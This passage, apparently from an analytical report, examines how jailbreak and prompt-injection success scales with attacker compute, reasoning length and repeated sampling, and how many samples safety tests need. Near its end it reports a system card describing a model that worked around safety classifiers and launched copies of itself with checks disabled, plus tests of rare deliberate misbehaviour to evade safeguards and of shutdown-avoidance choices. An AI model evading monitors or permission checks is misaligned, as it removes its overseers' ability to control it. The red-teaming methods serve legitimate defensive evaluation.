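The results were worse when an automated attacker could reword a harmful request up to 25 times. It succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity: once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, the remaining question often had legitimate uses, so the automatic grader may have counted helpful answers as successful attacks even when they didn't break OpenAI's policy. This is plausible, but the benefit of longer reasoning remains unproven against an adaptive attacker with a harmful request, the case that matters most for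 misuse.

Longer reasoning also failed to stop the strongest attacks, which succeeded nearly every time when given enough freedom. These attacks set the model's internal inputs directly, so they require access to its weights. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Such an attack makes the reasoning unusually short, so a provider can watch for it.

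Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They stopped at 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
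| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With 20 successes per level, these averages are rough, and the middle three are indistinguishable. If attempts were independent, the chance of success on each would have fallen from about 9% at the lowest level to 4% at the highest. That roughly doubles the work for someone making attempts by hand, but would make little difference to an automated attack. The levels are settings, not measured amounts of compute, so we can't estimate s from these results.

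### When attackers can see the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting it off early or prompting the model to continue. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. It also avoided revealing a secret contained in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. In both tests the prompt told the model what to protect or ignore, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that rule. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed, which matches OpenAI's result.

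These figures count only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then assumed that an attacker could read the reasoning, and counted a failure whenever the unwanted content appeared anywhere in it. On prompt injection, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. The model's robustness fell by roughly 60% on the secret-keeping test. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% across models.

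They explain the fall with the formula for repeated attempts, using tokens in place of samples. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance that L tokens reveal it is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real reasoning need not behave this way, since a model that decides early to refuse may have little left to reveal. The measure also guarantees the direction of the result, because a longer chain of reasoning keeps everything from the shorter one and can only add failures. The experiment is useful for showing how large the effect can be.

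The harm from attack-related content in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who injects instructions usually wants the model to act on them, so mentioning them in the reasoning does little harm if the final answer ignores them. But an attacker who wants a secret, or instructions for doing something dangerous, can use that information wherever it appears.

Hiding the reasoning removes most, but not all, of this problem. In a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model may also use tools while it reasons, so it can do damage before it writes an answer. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but about 87% with 8,000. The model had no real tools, so this is weaker evidence than a test of a deployed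 agent.

Wu and colleagues did not test parallel methods, but a provider that ran best-of-N and showed users every candidate's reasoning would presumably increase the exposure in the same way.

### Why reasoning needs a robust model

OpenAI also tested a vision version of o1 on images altered to fool a different model. The highest level of reasoning lowered the error rate only from 46% to 39%. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the gain was small because a model can use reasoning to follow a safety rule only if it still understands the input, which a strong attack can prevent. The paper predicts that extra inference compute helps more when the model's training data resembles the parts of the attacked input.

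The researchers tested this on three related vision models, one with no training against altered images, one with light training and one with heavy training. An attacker with access to the weights changed an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The defence was an instruction to trust a written description over the image, and the researchers added compute by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed.

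| Earlier training against attacks | No instruction | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained far more than the others, as the hypothesis predicts, but most of its gain came from adding the instruction in the first place. Repeating the description raised the average from 50.8 to 63.2, and each figure has a standard error of more than 8. The experiment therefore suggests that robust models make better use of a safety rule, but it is weaker evidence that they make better use of compute.

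A second test used step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model with no special training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with heavy training. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the 1% level, although the three gains don't differ by much. Model size did not make up for a lack of this training. On a harder version of the test, reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

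McDonald and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning. Thousands of extra tokens per image made it significantly more robust only after they had trained its vision component against attacks. Such training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the earlier comparison, the heavily trained model scored 62.0% on them without reasoning, against 69.5% for the model with no special training. The evidence comes mostly from small vision models, but if the pattern holds for text, a developer gains more from longer reasoning after adversarial training.

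### Parallel and sequential attacks

An attacker with a fixed number of queries can search in parallel or sequentially. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at OpenAI. With both methods, the same attacking model tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions, and a test case counted as a success if at least one attempt worked.

The attack success rate rose with the number of queries for both independent sampling and sequential search. Sequential search had a higher success rate with the same number of queries, and its advantage tended to grow as that number increased. A forecast based on independent samples, such as a power law in N, can therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

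Sequential search takes longer because each attempt has to wait for the reply to the previous one. On a hosted model, though, the number of queries usually matters more than the time, because the provider can see the queries.

Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to search in this way. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack and clearly better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red did better still. During training it sometimes had access to a full record of how the target had responded, which few outside attackers could get.

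### Training on the failures that search finds

A developer can turn the attacker's search into training data. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a varied group of defending models against each other. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing valid failures and the defenders for resisting attacks while completing their original tasks. In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way became more robust than those trained against an attacker that didn't improve. The full run used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest safety training run any developer has described publicly.

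OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. In a held-out exercise based on the competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model, and its success rate had fallen with each model since GPT-5.3. The researchers corrected one grading error and found that the model also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition. On other held-out attacks and tasks, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

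The result below 4% is impressive, but only the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6. It had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the model that tested it, and a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The human-written attacks were also a fixed set aimed at older models.

The figure is also an average across attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 87% of the time. The true chance is probably lower, because some scenarios are likely to be much easier to attack than others, and real products have safeguards that OpenAI left out of the test. Most of the training concerned prompt injection, and less of it covered jailbreaks for harmful content, so the result is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.6 would refuse a dangerous request.

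It is also hard to tell how much the extra compute improved robustness, because OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and each new model differed from the last in many other ways. The comparison does show one advantage for the defender, who can run an expensive search in private, fix what it finds before release, and spread the cost over every user.

### Counting operations instead of attempts

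The number of attempts is a poor measure of how much compute an attack uses, because one kind of attack runs the target model once per attempt and another runs it more than a hundred times. Several researchers therefore count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens.

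Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four types of attack on this scale and fitted a saturating exponential to each. In its usual form, this curve is

success = a(1 − e^(−bC))

where C is the attacker's compute, a is the ceiling and b is how quickly the attack approaches it. Independent attempts on a single prompt follow almost the same curve when p is small, with a ceiling of 100%. Attacks that used a language model to rewrite prompts tended to gain more per operation than those that used mathematical optimisation. Success also depended on the goal, and misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other harms.

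*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average compute at which an attack had succeeded on half of the HarmBench requests, with at most ten queries per request. The table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

| Type of attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation using the model's weights | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
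| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The larger model looks much safer against the first attack, mostly because running a model about 15 times the size increases the compute the attack needs. The other two figures are small partly because the total includes an 8-billion-parameter judge. On the smallest model, the judge accounts for over 90% of the compute used in a template attack, and that amount doesn't depend on the size of the target. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer without a judge would need much less compute.

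The success rate after ten queries fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one for optimisation, but only from 99% to 94% for templates. An attacker would choose the templates, so the extra size gives little protection in practice.

More training didn't always help the defender either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with a released copy from each stage of training. Within ten queries, templates succeeded on 50% of requests after the model was trained on example answers, 67% after it was trained on preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Templates needed slightly more compute against the version with extra training, but the success rate of optimisation rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while optimisation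 often produces text unlike anything a person would write.

The compute needed for an attack also varied by a factor of about five between kinds of harm in the safety-trained model. A single figure for all attacks can therefore overstate the compute needed to elicit one dangerous kind of harm. These tests used small open models and short searches, so they don't show how compute requirements grow over thousands of attempts on a frontier system.

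### Doubling both budgets

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured attack and defence together in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025). They turned open models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection, and counted an attack as successful if it made the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly before. This let them compare models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters without relying on a judge.

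The defence was adversarial training, which means attacking the model, training it on the successful and unsuccessful attempts along with ordinary examples, and repeating. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Without this training, larger models were not always harder to attack. The largest resisted attacks on film reviews much better than the smallest, but on spam a 6.7-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 124 million.

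Howe and colleagues then measured how much more compute the attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. The slope of this relationship on a log-log plot is the s from the start of this section. It was below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute.

The slope measures growth in compute, not the total used. Howe and colleagues count the attacker's compute for each example, but the developer trains only once. Suppose this training uses 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and an attack on one email uses a millionth of the pretraining compute. The attacker's total then equals the developer's after a thousand emails. Even if the developer falls further behind with each doubling of compute, attacks can still require too much compute to be worthwhile.

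Training also protected less well against unfamiliar attacks. Models trained against a strong attack resisted a weaker one, but training against a weak attack gave much less protection from a strong one. When the attacker put the adversarial text near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost more. When the text was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The slope was even less favourable to the defender in such cases.

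### What changes as models grow

Howe and colleagues also noticed that the defender's position improved with model size. When the defender used a given share of a model's pretraining compute, the attacker had to use a larger share against larger models than against smaller ones. They suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if this trend continues.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this trend by reanalysing their public data. He registered his plan before looking at the outcomes. For spam classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he calculated the compute, including the search for attacks to train on, needed to reduce attack success to 10% without losing more than two points of accuracy.

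The compute needed for the defence grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rose about 340-fold and the defence's compute about 33-fold. All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grew in proportion to size, and the defence's compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. Three other tasks had exponents from 0.35 to 0.49, although one of them was too uncertain to classify.

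This is good news for defenders, but the exponent may be too low. To save compute, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and they strengthened the attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and made the trend look flatter than it is. Only the four smallest sizes used the same number of rounds, and they are too few to settle the question, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. There is also a hint that compute rises faster among the larger models, which would make it risky to extrapolate to a frontier system thousands of times the size.

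The type of training mattered more than the amount. Classifiers trained against a weak attack did not reach the 10% target against the strong one at any model size. The strong attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. Canale therefore treats the exponent as a property of a particular defence and attack, and makes no claim about current assistants.

### Why the answers differ

Each result depends on which budget the researchers held fixed.

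| Source | Held fixed | Increased | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues | Model and attacker's effort | Hidden reasoning | Defender, where the rules are clear |
| Wu and colleagues | Model and attack | Visible reasoning | Attacker |
| Wallace and colleagues, first test | Target model | Attacker's queries | Attacker, more so with sequential search |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Attacking model and type of exercise | Training across model versions | Defender |
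| Wang and colleagues | Target model | Attacker's operations | Attacker, up to a ceiling |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Ten queries and 50% success | Model size | Defender, but little against cheap attacks |
| Howe and colleagues | Model size and 2% success | Both sides' compute | Attacker |
| Canale | Length of attack and 10% success | Model size | Defender, as a share of pretraining |

The last two rows seem to conflict but draw on the same experiments. Howe and colleagues compare compute budgets for a model of a given size, while Canale compares models of different sizes. Canale's attacker always gets 128 rounds of optimisation. The compute needed for each round grows in proportion to the model's size, so the attacker's budget stays at the same share of pretraining compute.

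If a developer makes a model ten times larger, Canale estimates that the defence costs about four times as much, even if the attacker also spends ten times as much to run the same attack. If the attacker's budget stays the same, they can run only a tenth as many rounds, which helps the defender further. But if the attacker can afford more rounds than before, the developer has to spend more on a model of that size, and the slope found by Howe and colleagues favours the attacker.

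Neither calculation allows for an attacker who finds a better method. In *Risk Under Pressure*, switching from optimisation to templates cut the compute needed to attack the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 94%, a far larger effect than most changes in budget would have. The attacking model's capability also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than its attacker. A developer can test a new model before release with an equally capable attacker, while outsiders may have only weaker models. That advantage shrinks after release if outsiders can get the new model to help attack copies of itself.

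## How much does one sample tell you about a model's safety?

A model that usually complies with a harmful request may still refuse it once by chance. To measure how much a single refusal proves, a tester can calculate how high the per-prompt rate p (the chance that one attempt gives a harmful answer) could be before that refusal would be surprising.

### What clean samples rule out

If n independent samples are all safe, the chance of that result was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since a model with a higher p would pass the same test less than one time in twenty. The limit is

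1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large. For n = 1 it is 95%, so one refusal rules out only values of p above 95%.

| Safe samples, with no failures | Upper limit on p | Chance of a harmful answer in 1,000 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3.0% |
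| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

Suppose a developer wants an attacker with 1,000 attempts at a prompt to have less than a 1% chance of success. Then p must be below about one in 100,000, and showing this directly takes about 300,000 clean samples. For a 1% risk, the tester always needs about 300 clean samples for each attempt the attacker has. Testing 159 requests, the size of the HarmBench set in the attack forecasts, would take 48 million samples. A single harmful answer during the test raises the number of samples needed for that prompt to about 470,000.

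These limits assume that the tester knows nothing else about the prompt. Results on other prompts can help, as in the Beta-based forecasts of Feng and colleagues, but one sample still adds little. In the Beta(1, 9) benchmark, where p averages 10%, a single refusal lowers the expected p for that prompt only to 9.1%. An attacker with 1,000 attempts would still have a 99% chance of success.

### One sample on each of many prompts

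Safety benchmarks usually send each prompt once and report an average. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from some population all get safe answers, the average chance of a harmful answer across that population is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Two different models could produce this result. One has a 0.3% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, so an attacker who repeats a prompt 1,000 times has a 95% chance of success. The other always gives a harmful answer to 0.3% of the prompts and never to the rest, so repeating a prompt doesn't help, but an attacker who finds one of the bad prompts succeeds on the first try.

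With a fixed number of samples, the best way to measure the average is to sample each prompt once. Repeating a prompt reduces only the noise from sampling its answer, while adding a new prompt also reduces the noise from the choice of prompts. A single-sample benchmark score is an unbiased estimate of the average, but it can't distinguish the two models, and success at N depends on the difference between them.

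### How often a second sample changes the verdict

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Every model answered each of 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

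At a temperature of 1, the five answers to a prompt got mixed labels for 19.4% of prompts, averaged over the four models. At a temperature of 0, the figure was 7.8%. In theory a model at a temperature of 0 always gives the same answer, but rounding differences on the graphics processors probably change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Llama gave five identical answers for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%, or 154 prompts. For 9 of those 154, the judge gave the identical answers different labels.

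Larsen also compared Llama's single answers with the majority label of all 20, using a different judge. A single answer gave the wrong label for about 7.5% of prompts. When the temperature was fixed and five answers were the standard, the error rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. With results from several temperatures combined, three samples per prompt raised agreement to 95%, and Larsen recommends at least that many in such cases.

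The majority label is a reasonable standard for a model's usual behavior, but not for its resistance to a persistent attacker. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", and a tester who sees one refusal has classified the prompt correctly. But an attacker would need only about 20 attempts to get the model to comply. Even three refusals in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a compliance probability p as high as 63%.

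Some of Larsen's flips are mild. The label changed across the 20 answers for 24.9% of prompts, but for only 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm were very stable. So you can't infer much from an average flip rate about how consistently a model refuses the most dangerous requests.

Full compliance appeared at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, or 13%. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need about two attempts for the median combination in this group. But these are the easy cases, because each produced a harmful answer within 20 tries. For the other 87%, the absence of full compliance in 20 answers implies only that the average p is below 14%.

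### A hundred samples on fewer prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. A benchmark-style test drew three answers per prompt at a temperature of 0. A longer test drew 100 answers at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

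Gemma and GPT-OSS scored almost the same in the three-sample test, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. The table gives their failure rates over 100 samples per prompt at the same temperature.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also answers with no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on how failure is defined. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide real differences in reliability.

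The number of samples can't explain this gap, however, because an average failure rate has the same expected value with three samples as with 100. The paper scores an answer with no explicit refusal at half a point and harmful or incoherent text at zero, so the rates in the longer test correspond to scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. These are too far below 0.978 and 0.989 for the difference to be chance. The two tests probably combined or judged the answers differently.

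More samples do show which prompts fail occasionally. For every model, a smaller share of prompts had no failures after the longer test. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (April 2026) applied the same method to the same four models with about 225 prompts. It found no failures in three samples for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, and estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 samples. That many samples are enough to find common failures, but a prompt that fails 0.1% of the time would still have a 95% chance of showing no failures in 50 samples.

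### When a search finds one harmful answer

People can also read too much into a harmful answer. If a tester tries a prompt once and gets a harmful answer, p is at least 5% with 95% confidence, because a lower p would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Even 5% is far above the one in 100,000 the developer wanted, so one attempt can show that a prompt fails that standard but not that it meets it.

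If the harmful answer was the only one in 1,000 attempts, the best estimate of p is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%. If whoever publishes the answer doesn't say how many attempts it took, readers learn only that p is above zero. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a screenshot from such a search looks the same whether the model gives that answer half the time or once in 10,000 tries.

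The prompt may be rare as well. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that optimizing a prompt can reveal behavior too unusual to occur in practice and can miss behavior that ordinary prompts would bring out. An answer that a model gives once in 100,000 times to a common question will reach many ordinary users, while one that it gives half the time to a strange string of characters may never reach any.

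A harmful answer found by search shows that the model can produce it, but not that it tends to. For dangerous instructions, the ability may be all that matters, since many people can use one copy. To show that a model tends to seek power or deceive its users, researchers need to measure how often it does so on prompts chosen without knowing how the model would respond.

### Forecasting the worst query in a large deployment

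Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate rare risks without hundreds of thousands of samples per prompt. Their method uses information that a yes-or-no result discards. A query with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer and one with a 0.0001% chance will both usually get a safe answer, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to get an unsafe one. The method has four steps.

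1. For each query in a test set, estimate its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer shows the behavior in question.
2. Give each query the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

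The tester can do the first step by sampling many answers to each query. To find the probability of one specific text, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. This takes one pass through the model and can measure a p far too small to find by sampling. But it counts only one wording, so the true chance of the behavior is higher.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form. In this form, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Biroli's barrier height is also −log p, so the lowest barrier among the queries falls as a power law in the number of queries.

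Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has p = 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. The forecasts in the last two rows use the same factor.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |

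Feng and colleagues forecast results for more attempts at a fixed set of prompts, while this forecast is for a larger number of different prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query was to produce one specific harmful text for its substance. They then used evaluation sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them.

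The tail method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average it was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more worrying for a developer than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

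The researchers also forecast the chance that a model gives at least one harmful answer when it answers up to 500,000 queries once each. Their forecasts from 1,000 evaluation queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance can be high even if every query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 500,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

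In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, regardless of its other wording. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of p for the worst query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether p would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases.

Jones and colleagues also tested behavior that users don't ask for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, and 14 when none of the instructions in the evaluation set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does on a real task.

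### What the forecast assumes about future queries

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Test queries drawn from past usage or a small public trial can represent ordinary users, but an attacker who rewords a request after each refusal soon leaves that distribution. People may also find new uses for a model after its release.

The line is fitted to only ten queries, so an unusual evaluation set can shift it a lot. The largest deployment in the worst-query tests was 900 times the size of the evaluation set, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues understate the risk when they describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. Biroli's exponent drifted over a few orders of magnitude, and a line that fits the ten worst queries in 1,000 could bend in the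 same way.

A developer can keep updating the forecast after release, when real use provides a much larger sample. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching copies of itself with those checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 samples would miss the behavior about 90% of the time.

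### Which system cards count the attempts?

In 2026 some developers began publishing how often attacks succeed when the attacker gets more than one attempt. The clearest figures are for prompt injection, so they don't measure how often a model refuses a harmful request from its user.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to VentureBeat, it breaks down success rates by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. An attack on a restricted coding task failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, the attack did much better:

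| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | – |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The actual rate rose more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, as in the benchmarks of maths problems and harmful requests. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would have left out most of the risk, and extrapolating from it as if every attempt had the same chance would have overestimated how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

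The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which was released in July. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In its September card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

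A result at one number of attempts is consistent with a wide range of results at others. If all the scenarios in the Opus 5 test were equally hard, 2.0% at 15 attempts would imply 74% at 1,000. If the successes all came from a few weak scenarios and the rest were immune, the figure would stay at 2.0%. Results at 1, 15 and 200 attempts would help distinguish these cases.

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The formula used for clean samples puts the success rate in similar scenarios below 2.3% with 95% confidence. Attackers choose scenarios that suit them, so their success rate could be higher.

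VentureBeat found no attack success rates by number of attempts in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI has since reported results over repeated attempts for GPT-6 Astra. Even when two companies report results for the same number of attempts, their figures aren't comparable unless the attackers, scenarios and safeguards also match.

### Correct, safe or typical

Many products choose among several samples before showing the user one. This selection has different effects on how far the user can trust the answer to be correct, to be safe, and to represent how the model usually behaves.

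If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is equally good whether the model found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth. But when a reward model picks the answer, the size of the search matters, because the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers may not carry over to the highest-scoring ones.

Safety can also be a property of the text, so a reader who can judge an answer doesn't need to know how many others the system rejected. Other readers have to rely on the filter and the reward model, and on tests of both at the number of samples (N) that the product uses.

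Selection does the most to weaken an answer as evidence about the model. Suppose a product draws 16 answers to each request, and its scorer always ranks harmful ones last. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, the user sees a harmful answer only when all 16 are harmful, which has probability p^16. Even if half the model's answers are harmful, this happens only once in about 65,000 requests. After seeing 100 clean answers to a prompt, the user can conclude that p^16 is below 3%, but this only puts p below 80%. Without selection, 100 clean answers would put p itself below 3%.

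The displayed answers are still good evidence about the product, as long as the provider doesn't change it. If the provider reduces the number of samples, replaces the scorer or offers direct access to the model, the clean record no longer applies. Inferring the system's safety from single answers is safer, but gives only a loose bound. If single answers are harmful 0.1% of the time, a system that shows one of 16 independent answers can be harmful at most 1.6% of the time, whatever scorer it uses. OpenAI similarly infers from one setting to another when it uses GPT-5.5's test results as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro.

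Selection can make a model look more capable as well as safer. Someone who saw only the programming problems that Gemma-2B solved within 10,000 attempts, without knowing how many attempts it made, could badly overestimate its chance of solving the next problem.

Even unselected samples are evidence about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in deployment as in the test. Anthropic's September card includes a test of whether a model can deliberately take an action very rarely, which could help it evade safeguards. A model that misbehaved once in a million answers would have a 74% chance of passing a test of 300,000 samples, and would then misbehave about 1,000 times in a billion answers.
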